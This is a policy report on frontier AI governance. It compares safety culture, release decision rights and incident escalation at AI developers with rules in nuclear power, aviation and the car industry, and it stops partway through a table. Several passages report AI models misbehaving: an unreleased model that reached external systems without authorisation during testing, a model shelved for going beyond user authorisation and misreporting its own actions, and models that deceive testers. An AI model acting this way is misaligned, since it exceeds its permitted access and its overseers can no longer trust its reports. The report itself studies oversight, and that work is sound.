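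Forty-four of the studies described ways to strengthen psychological safety, such as coaching, regular feedback and more supportive leadership, but there was limited evidence that these methods work or that their effects last. The review also included studies on "human factors" in general, so its total overstates the amount of research on psychological safety itself. A team that writes better code faster would not necessarily stop a dangerous release. Kroll and his co-authors make the same complaint about research on psychological safety in general, which measures productivity and profit more often than safety.

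No study appears to have measured psychological safety inside a frontier developer and compared it with how the company handled a dangerous finding. The nearest evidence comes from interviews and workplace observation. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which people working on responsible AI said organisational structures and incentives hindered them. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on practices they thought important. These accounts make it plausible that the mechanism operates in AI companies, but they can't show how often or how much harm it causes.

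There are too few frontier developers for a useful correlation between companies. But a large developer has many teams, so it could run a study like Edmondson's hospital study, comparing each team's survey answers with the number of problems it reports. The company would have to cooperate, and it might not want to publish the result.

### What other industries require

#### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its Safety Culture Policy Statement in 2011. It defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit to putting safety above competing goals. It then lists nine traits of a positive culture:

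- leaders' safety values and actions;
- finding and resolving problems;
- personal accountability;
- work processes that maintain safety;
- continuous learning;
- an environment for raising concerns;
- effective communication about safety;
- a respectful work environment;
- a questioning attitude.

The NRC expects its licensees to have a positive safety culture, but it sets out this expectation in a policy statement rather than a regulation, so it can't fine a plant just because the staff lack a questioning attitude. But a binding NRC rule prohibits retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns.

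Inspectors mostly assess culture through its consequences. If they find a valve in the wrong position, they also ask why, and they may learn that operators had noticed and said nothing. They can record this as a cultural cause, and a pattern of similar causes leads to closer scrutiny. A plant whose performance has seriously deteriorated gets a much fuller review, including an independent assessment of its culture through methods such as surveys and interviews. The NRC strengthened this part of its oversight after 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its reactor oversight process, so the details may change.

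This method avoids grading a company's culture in the abstract. The AI Office could do something similar when a developer reports an incident late, by asking who knew about it first, whom they told and why the report stopped there. The answers would be more informative than a statement that the company values openness.

#### Aviation

Aviation authorities require many companies to run a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first imposed this on airlines and in 2024 extended it to charter operators and certain aircraft manufacturers, among others. The binding rule, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, requires companies to have a senior executive accountable for safety, a confidential system for employees to report hazards, and a policy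 that defines unacceptable behaviour. FAA inspectors can check whether each of these exists and works.

A company can have formal safety procedures and still have a poor safety culture. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety processes, and an expert panel reported to the FAA in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's procedures followed the accepted framework for safety management systems, but that senior managers and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. It learned this largely by surveying and interviewing employees, since the written procedures would not have revealed it.

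Aviation addresses the problem of punishment through *just culture*. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, staff are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Aviation organisations in the EU must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules to put this into practice. Employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks the protections.

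At an AI developer, just culture would protect an engineer who accidentally ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model and reported the mistake, but not one who deliberately altered the results. Campos and colleagues describe just culture simply as a culture without retaliation for speaking up. This omits the limit on protection, which matters because staff are more likely to accept leniency towards honest mistakes if they know it doesn't extend to misconduct.

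#### Cars

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a firmer requirement on safety culture than any of the AI instruments. Its 2018 edition states that an organisation "shall create, foster, and sustain a safety culture". An annex gives paired examples of poor and good cultures. In a poor one, cost and schedule take precedence over safety, nobody can trace who is accountable for a decision, and colleagues treat a dissenter as a bad team player.

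The annex is only informative, so an assessor can't fail a company for matching one of the bad examples. Measure 8.3's indicators have much the same status. But ISO 26262's bad examples are more useful than a list of virtues, because employees can recognise them. Few companies would claim that reviewers who object are popular if that were plainly false, though most would claim to have an open culture.

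UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, covers culture as part of a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a product is acceptably safe. The developer has to explain how its organisation supports safety, and an independent assessor checks the argument. Such a standard is harder to satisfy with a copied template policy, since the assessor can ask how the policy supports the claim of safety, but a skilled writer can still make a weak organisation sound convincing.

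US law does not generally require companies to follow either car standard, but carmakers can require their suppliers to do so. Some AI developers come under ISO 26262 in this way. NVIDIA, for example, follows it when developing the computers and software it sells for automated driving. Supplying a safety-critical industry may help explain why the company's safety framework is unusually specific about culture, though this could be coincidence.

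The table compares these rules with the AI instruments.

| Instrument | What it requires on culture | How binding it is | How anyone assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC policy statement (2011) | A positive safety culture, with nine listed traits | Regulator's expectation; separate legal ban on retaliation | Inspectors trace faults to cultural causes; independent assessment at badly performing plants |
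| FAA Part 5 | Accountable executive, confidential hazard reporting, disciplinary policy | Legal duty | FAA inspectors review the system and how it operates |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Internal rules that implement just culture | Legal duty | National authorities; staff can complain to a designated body |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | "Shall" create, foster and sustain a safety culture; examples in an annex | Voluntary, but carmakers can make it a condition of supply | Safety audits and assessments, with more independence for more serious hazards |
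| UL 4600 | Culture as part of the safety case | Voluntary | Independent assessor reviews the argument and evidence |
| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Promotion of a healthy risk culture; seven example indicators | Accepted way of showing compliance; the indicators are optional | AI Office can request documents; no set method for culture |
| NIST GOVERN 4 | Policies and practices for a safety-first mindset | Suggestion | No inspector |
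| ISO/IEC 42001 | A note encourages managers to model responsible culture | Suggestion, even for certified companies | Auditor may ask, but can't refuse a certificate over it |
| California SB 53 | No duty to promote culture | Silence, apart from whistleblower protection | State can penalise a company that breaks its own written promises |

The binding rules in the upper half of the table mostly concern things an inspector can find, such as a reporting system or a disciplinary policy. Provisions on culture as a whole are usually expectations or parts of voluntary standards, so AI rules are not unusual in lacking firm requirements on culture. They lag further behind in assessment, because nuclear and aviation inspectors routinely visit sites and interview staff, while no AI regulator yet has an established method for examining culture.

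### Can a rule create a culture?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy) argues that many engineers misunderstand culture. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, it warns against treating culture like an operating system that a company can install. It argues that an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power produce its culture, which then determines which safety actions staff regard as legitimate. Culture makes it possible for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot succeeds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delay or a loss to avoid a crash.

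On this view, a company could introduce every indicator in Measure 8.3 without becoming safer. The paper cites experiments in which a person told to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was a formality. An official critic at an AI company could have the same problem if colleagues listened politely and then went ahead as planned.

Campos and colleagues, at SaferAI, make culture one of six parts of risk governance, alongside functions such as board oversight and audit. Their section on culture covers speaking up, anonymous reporting and the tone set by senior leaders. They include culture because people several levels below senior management create, influence and notice risks, and no committee can supervise all of these people.

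Campos and his co-authors want measurable indicators of a model's dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that trigger specific responses when crossed. They propose nothing similar for culture, although they warn that a poor culture can lead managers to underestimate risk systematically. The omission is understandable, since a company could easily manipulate a culture score. But it makes culture, on which honest reporting depends, one of the hardest parts of their framework to check.

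The two positions conflict less than they first appear to. Campos and his co-authors combine culture with formal powers and independent checks, which is roughly what Kroll and colleagues say it needs. And *Unsafe at any AUC* itself praises a practice that technology companies introduced deliberately. In *site reliability engineering*, a discipline for keeping online services running, each team gets an "error budget". A service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the team uses up this budget, it delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually override the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

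The error budget changed how staff behaved because leaders had agreed in advance to accept delays, so engineers no longer had to win the same argument before every launch. An AI developer could make a similar commitment about unresolved safety findings. The comparison is limited, as the paper acknowledges, because reliable services are good for business, so companies had their own reasons to keep the promise. According to the paper, where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside pressure such as regulation is needed to make it keep the commitment.

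There is also evidence that regulation can produce the appearance of safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident. It found that formal compliance procedures let serious problems persist through what the researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Boeing's well-designed procedures had a similar weakness. Both cases count against rules that companies can satisfy with documents alone, but neither shows that the companies would have been safer without rules.

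The most defensible approach is probably to require the conditions that a good culture needs and leave the culture to the company. A law can ban retaliation, require a reporting channel and give someone the authority to delay a release, but it can't make a manager want to hear bad news. An engineer who has legal protection and can report a problem to someone else depends less on the manager's attitude.

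### The missing accident record

A more basic objection is that AI developers have no equivalent of the accidents from which other industries learned. Aviation investigators can study decades of crashes and many more near misses. Campos and colleagues note that the FAA can set a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no comparable figure, and no catastrophe of the kind the frameworks aim to prevent has occurred, so nobody can test whether developers with better cultures have fewer of them. Kierans and colleagues, who favour the comparison with nuclear power, concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear compared with those of a reactor.

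Kroll and colleagues would reply that the technology matters less than the organisation around it. They find suppressed bad news, constant haste and misplaced incentives in disasters as different as Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite harm that AI has already caused, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018 and when a health-care algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. If the same organisational failures recur across such different technologies, AI developers have little reason to wait for a catastrophe of their own before addressing them.

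This reply is persuasive but not conclusive, because the cases are all disasters. Many organisations are rushed, optimistic and dismissive of bad news, and most never cause a catastrophe. Nobody can say how much these habits raise the risk without knowing how common they are in organisations that stayed safe. The safety climate studies partly fill this gap because they include workplaces with few accidents, but they measure injuries such as falls and burns. A factory with few falls can still be vulnerable to an explosion, and a developer that handles routine bugs well could be unprepared for a model that deceives its testers.

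The objection is strongest against precise requirements, such as a minimum score on a culture survey, because no evidence shows what the minimum should be. It is much weaker against protected reporting. Aviation has a record of near misses partly because pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes without automatically losing their jobs. If AI developers wait for an accident record before they protect people who report problems, they will lose many of the smaller warnings that could have helped them build that record.

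## How the decision to train or release a model is made, and who can object

Protecting people who give warnings does little good unless someone can hold a model back in response. Most instruments let the developer choose that person. The company is expected to write down who is responsible for each part of the risk, but almost no instrument outside China gives anyone a veto over a release.

### What the rules ask for

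The EU Code has the most detail. Measure 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires a signatory's safety framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each one:

- *Oversight* means supervising the company's whole process for managing systemic risk. It normally belongs to a committee of the board.
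- *Ownership* means managing the risk itself. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, and to the managers under them.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping the owners and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments. A chief risk officer might do this.
- *Assurance* means telling the board whether the process is adequate. It usually falls to internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

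For example, when a company using the three lines model prepares to launch a coding agent, the head of product is in the first line and owns the risk. The chief risk officer, in the second line, assesses the agent separately and may conclude that its safeguards are too weak. Some months later, an internal auditor, in the third line, checks whether that assessment was sound. The board committee hears from all three.

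To qualify for the measure's safe harbour, a signatory must keep the executive who monitors risk out of research and product development, because someone with both jobs would be judging a launch they had promised to deliver. A signatory can still combine the jobs, but must then justify the arrangement to the AI Office. Smaller companies face lighter requirements and can assign oversight to a single board member.

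The Code doesn't require the monitoring executive to agree to a release. Commitment 4 allows a signatory to go ahead only if it has determined that the systemic risk is acceptable, but the signatory writes its own criteria, and Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who makes the determination. If a signatory's framework gave the final decision to the head of product, that person could overrule the chief risk officer and the signatory would probably still comply with both provisions.

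NIST's framework addresses the same issues in its GOVERN 2 category, which calls for clear, documented roles and trained staff. One of its outcomes is that executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. The closest the framework comes to a go/no-go rule is a suggestion, under the "manage" function, that an organisation determine whether development or deployment should proceed.

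ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter for companies that want a certificate. Top managers must assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and tell staff about them, and an auditor can refuse a certificate if they haven't done so. The standard leaves the choice of roles mostly to the company, so a firm with no independent risk officer can still pass.

From December 2027, Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This applies to developers of general-purpose models only if they also provide a high-risk system.

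California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its internal governance practices for carrying out its framework, and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk practices, because they have much of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. A developer could therefore satisfy the governance clause by writing that its chief executive decides alone, provided that this is how it makes decisions in practice.

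Unlike the other frameworks, China's gives a committee within the institution a veto. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, companies, universities and research institutes that work in ethically sensitive areas of fields such as AI must set up an ethics review committee, and researchers need its approval before they begin. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the institution. In August 2025 China's industry ministry published draft rules that adapt this system to AI. This veto is stronger on paper than anything in the EU Code, but the institution appoints the committee's members. The system also grew out of research ethics, which usually deals with consent, privacy and fairness. A committee chosen to review those issues may not know how to judge whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

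### Who decides at three companies

Since these rules leave so much to the developer, the company frameworks largely determine who can stop a model. OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* is its own policy on severe risks, and the latest published version appears to be from April 2025. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

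That committee has more power than the framework's word "oversight" suggests. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, she said in a statement that the committee could halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it. But the framework does not require the committee's consent for an ordinary launch.

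The newer document adds a role for OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for complying with the EU Code and whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. It refers readers back to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work. The Irish directors therefore oversee a process in which the leadership of another company in the group makes the final decision. They may get good information about that process, but the document doesn't give them the power to stop a launch.

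The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers disasters that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A risk between these thresholds falls under the document that regulators see, but the main description of who decides is in the Preparedness Framework.

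Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has the chief executive decide together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. It requires a *Risk Report* on the dangers of the company's models every three to six months. Internal experts write the report, and other staff comment on gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report and the comments, and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models that depend on it.

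After these two have approved the report, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. But if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. Staff write an argument that the safeguards are good enough, and the "appropriate" corporate governance body must accept it. The previous version gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies. An outsider can't tell which council would decide in a given case, who sits on it, or whether anyone could overrule it.

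| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Internal teams, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Internal teams, in a safety case |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who comment on the draft; usually outside experts too | No named body |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" governance body |
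| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The policy sets no procedure; the board has its ordinary powers over executives | No named body |
| When the board must approve first | No case specified | When marginal risk plays a major role | No case specified |

The companies also differ on who can change their policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and others can each propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. These procedures matter because a company can remove an inconvenient commitment before a launch instead of breaking it.

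### One model, two procedures

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it helps people with basic scientific training do much better on a proxy task for making a known biological weapon. The result is slightly above the warning threshold the company had set in advance. The model is due for release in three weeks.

At OpenAI, this would probably happen:

1. Staff decide whether the model has really reached the threshold that the Preparedness Framework calls "High". The test result doesn't settle this. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" that also considers how reliable the test was. Staff might conclude that the participants were unusually able. They might also play safe, since the company has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out.
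2. The staff's findings go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can ask for deeper testing, which might take longer than three weeks.
3. If the group accepts that the model is at the High level, the company has to show in a Safeguards Report that its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. No number defines "sufficiently", so the group has to use its judgement.
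4. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, the group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections. Leadership then decides, and it can reject the advice.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can step in. It has to know about the disagreement in time and choose to act.

OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that conditions have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI makes all these assessments itself.

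At Anthropic, the same result would have a less dramatic effect:

1. Experts decide whether the model can significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background to make such weapons. Anthropic no longer ties this to specific tests, because it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.
2. Passing the threshold does not in itself stop the launch. The company's plan for this danger is to maintain or improve protections it already has, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft.
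3. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The policy doesn't define which ones are relevant, though a launch like this surely would be.
4. If the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis when it releases the model. Otherwise the public account can wait for the next Risk Report, perhaps months later. Anthropic judges what "significantly" means.
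5. The Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy sets no maximum, so the chief executive and the officer could accept a high risk if they thought the benefits were high enough.
6. The board and the trust see the decision afterwards, unless marginal risk played "a major role". The policy doesn't make anyone outside management responsible for deciding whether it did.

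OpenAI's policy ties release more closely to the threshold by requiring adequate safeguards before a High-level model is released. Anthropic's policy makes a second named person responsible for the decision, and gives the board and the trust a say when the company argues that its rivals are just as dangerous. Neither policy defines its important terms, and a tester who disagreed with the result could be overruled at almost every step without anyone breaking the policy.

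Anthropic keeps a better record of disagreement. The written comments on a Risk Report go to the board and the trust along with the report, so an executive can't leave them out. At least 200 employees also see the full report before or after publication, and nearly all staff see a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026 the policy promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed this because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Two hundred informed readers are still far more than most boards would have to deal with, but they are commenting on a decision that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make. The policy doesn't explain what happens if those two disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto.

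### Decisions about training and internal use

A company's staff may use a model for months before the company debates releasing it, and the model can cause harm during that time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. A go/no-go decision limited to public release would have come too late to prevent this.

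OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) links the company's changes to this incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a model called Astra might reach "Critical", the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and tightened its research systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

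Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The rule is unusual because it applies to training as well as release, but the halt ends when "we" have specified a standard. The rule itself doesn't require the board or anybody outside the company to agree that the standard is high enough, so the people who want to resume training could also be the people who decide that the conditions for resuming it are met.

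Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presents a full safety case as an aspiration and the current guidelines as a first attempt. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. This is sensible because a model in a sealed test environment poses different risks from a model with access to the company's code. The structure would be more useful if the company also named the person who decides that a model can move from one stage to the next. The Frontier Governance Framework allows internal use to be approved when the remaining risk is acceptable, but that passage doesn't identify who approves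 it.

Anthropic requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant development decisions as well as deployments, but most of its specific duties on internal use concern reporting afterwards. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment, or of automating AI research, than models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next Risk Report, it must also assess whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable. Such reviews are good practice, and few other frameworks require them. However, a model could do serious damage in its first week of use, before either document appeared.

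In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework's safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Of the three frameworks, this one comes closest to requiring advance approval for internal use, but only for models with that capability, and it still doesn't name the body that would give the approval.

The law is slowly starting to cover decisions made before a model's release. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Under the EU Code, a signatory must, at a minimum, complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. During development, lighter tests at set points are enough unless those tests or other evidence show that more is needed.

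### Can anyone really challenge the decision?

An advisory body can meet every month, read every report and still make no difference. Bank regulators ran into this problem with the mathematical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that made *effective challenge* its guiding principle. Under the guidance, such a challenge depends on three things:

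- *Incentives.* Reviewers need a reason to find problems. This is easier if they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on the model going ahead.
- *Competence.* They have to understand the model well enough to criticise it.
- *Influence.* They need the authority, standing and support from senior managers to make someone act on the criticism.

The guidance never had the force of law, and the OCC has since moved to loosen how banks apply it. In October 2025, the OCC told smaller banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year, and said it was considering broader changes. The guidance never applied to AI developers as developers, but it is still a useful test for them because a reviewer with only two of the three qualities will usually fail. For example, a competent, independent reviewer without influence can object to a release but is unlikely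 to change the decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does best on competence. Its members are internal safety leaders, and they can draw on outside experts. They also depend on the staff who run the tests, and it is disputed whether those staff still have their own team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. If the report is right, the advisory group might now get its evidence from people spread across teams with other priorities.

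The group's incentives are mixed. Safety leaders have professional reasons to find problems, and their reputations would suffer if a model they had approved caused a disaster. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can decline to renew them, so a member who has opposed two launches might reasonably hesitate to oppose a third. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework, so outsiders can't check how many of them also have a stake in releasing products.

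The group's main weakness is its limited influence. The April 2025 framework, the one SaferAI scored, lets leadership overrule the group and also make decisions without its participation, so that the group can't block a launch by delaying its advice. That concern is reasonable, since a committee that could delay a release indefinitely would have an unintended veto, but the company could have solved the problem with a deadline. In practice, leadership would find it awkward to reject its own safety leaders' advice, and those leaders could take their case to the board, so the group probably has more influence than the text gives it. This extra influence depends on the personalities involved and could disappear with a change of chief executive.

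Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal influence, because deployments need the officer's approval. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The current policy doesn't prevent the officer from also running research. An officer who did so would be well placed to judge the models but would also have a strong reason to want them to succeed. That person could not fill the monitoring role in the EU Code's safe harbour, though Anthropic could give that role to another executive.

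#### What most companies have written

These two companies are more explicit than most. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

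The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. It was also unclear who made the final go/no-go decision or could veto it. They concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight of safety decisions were largely absent, which would leave little to restrain a chief executive under commercial pressure.

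The low scores are hard to excuse on grounds of scientific uncertainty. The researchers suggest the gap between typical and best practice may be widest on governance because companies can copy established arrangements from other industries. A company can appoint a risk officer without solving a research problem such as how to measure whether a model can deceive its testers. Even a company with a good committee should write down who holds the veto, so that staff know whom to take objections to.

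### A release stopped and a review skipped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to run ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, the following month. The company said the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

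This is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop a launch for safety reasons, at real commercial cost and only weeks before the planned date. It is weaker evidence that the written procedure works. Neither evaluation corresponds directly to the three kinds of capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). The framework does require safeguards against misaligned behaviour in some highly capable models, so the evaluations may still be connected to it. But the company explained its decision by comparing the model with the previous one, which sounds more like a judgement by senior staff than the application of a threshold.

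Outside experts welcomed the decision but worried about how OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said there should be a way to determine how companies make such decisions, and that the decisions should not depend solely on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because carmakers have agreed tests for brakes. But it also supports Barez's point, because a carmaker that skipped those tests would answer to a regulator, whereas OpenAI set its own standard and could have lowered it.

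The timing makes the case harder to generalise from. OpenAI had spent the previous six weeks explaining the Hugging Face incident and promising better safeguards, so releasing a model that was worse at staying within its authorisation would have been especially embarrassing. Without the recent incident, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

A review can also fail simply because a company skips it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that was supposed to approve releases of the companies' most powerful models. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, recounts in *The Optimist* (2025) that an OpenAI director learned of the test when an employee stopped him in a hallway after a board meeting. Microsoft at first denied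 that the test had used the model. In 2024 it confirmed to *The New York Times* that the test had gone ahead before the safety board reviewed it, and said the safety board had approved it later.

No serious harm from the test is known, and later approval suggests that the board might have agreed anyway. But the launch bypassed the board, even though it had the clear job and formal authority that reformers ask for. OpenAI's directors, who were responsible for overseeing the company, found out by chance. A more powerful committee would not have helped, because nobody asked it. It would have helped if engineers had been unable to switch the model on without a recorded approval, and if the directors had automatically received a list of every deployment.

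### The companies' case for discretion

One of the two main arguments companies make for keeping decisions flexible is about competition. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

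The current policy explains the reasoning more fully with a hypothetical. If one careful developer stopped for six months while three careless ones continued, the careless companies would end up with the best models and the most customers, and the careful one would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not.

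The argument is reasonable for one company alone, but more troubling when every developer uses it, because each can justify carrying on by deciding that the others won't stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A company using the argument must also judge how careful its rivals are, which it is badly placed to do fairly. Anthropic's requirement that the board and the trust approve any report that relies heavily on this reasoning is a good response, because it adds scrutiny where the temptation to carry on is strongest. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was partly meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The approval rule serves that aim, even though the commitment about when to stop became weaker.

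The other argument is that tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly, and a fixed rule can force a company to follow the wrong procedure. Anthropic, for example, found that reassessing models every three months pushed staff to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It stopped asking the board to approve evaluations in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. It also came to regard detailed lists of controls for future models as too rigid.

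This argument is persuasive about tests and safeguards, since nobody in 2023 could have written a good list of the evaluations a model would need in 2026, but it is much less persuasive about procedure. Uncertainty about biology tests is no reason to let a chief executive decide without hearing from the safety group, or to leave unclear who has a veto. If anything, vague thresholds make procedure more important, because more depends on the judgement of the people deciding.

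Without giving up any freedom over thresholds, a company could promise that its chief executive will send the board written reasons before releasing a model against the advisory group's recommendation. This would delay a smooth launch by a few hours, but it would give the directors a chance to intervene before release if the launch had not gone smoothly.

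## How warnings and incidents are escalated

A chief executive or a board can step in only if somebody tells them about a problem in time. A good escalation procedure has five parts:

- *A trigger* that tells staff what to report. "An agent has reached the internet without permission" works as a trigger, whereas "serious concerns" leaves each person to guess what counts.
- *A named recipient*, such as an on-call safety lead who answers the phone at weekends.
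- *A time limit* for reporting the problem and for responding to it.
- *Authority to stop work*, so that the recipient can pause a test without first having to find an executive.
- *A record* of what staff saw, whom they told and why they acted as they did. Without one, the next person who notices the same sign may treat it as new.

The main instruments cover these parts unevenly.

| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Authority to stop work | Record |
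|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Nobody named | Kept for at least five years |
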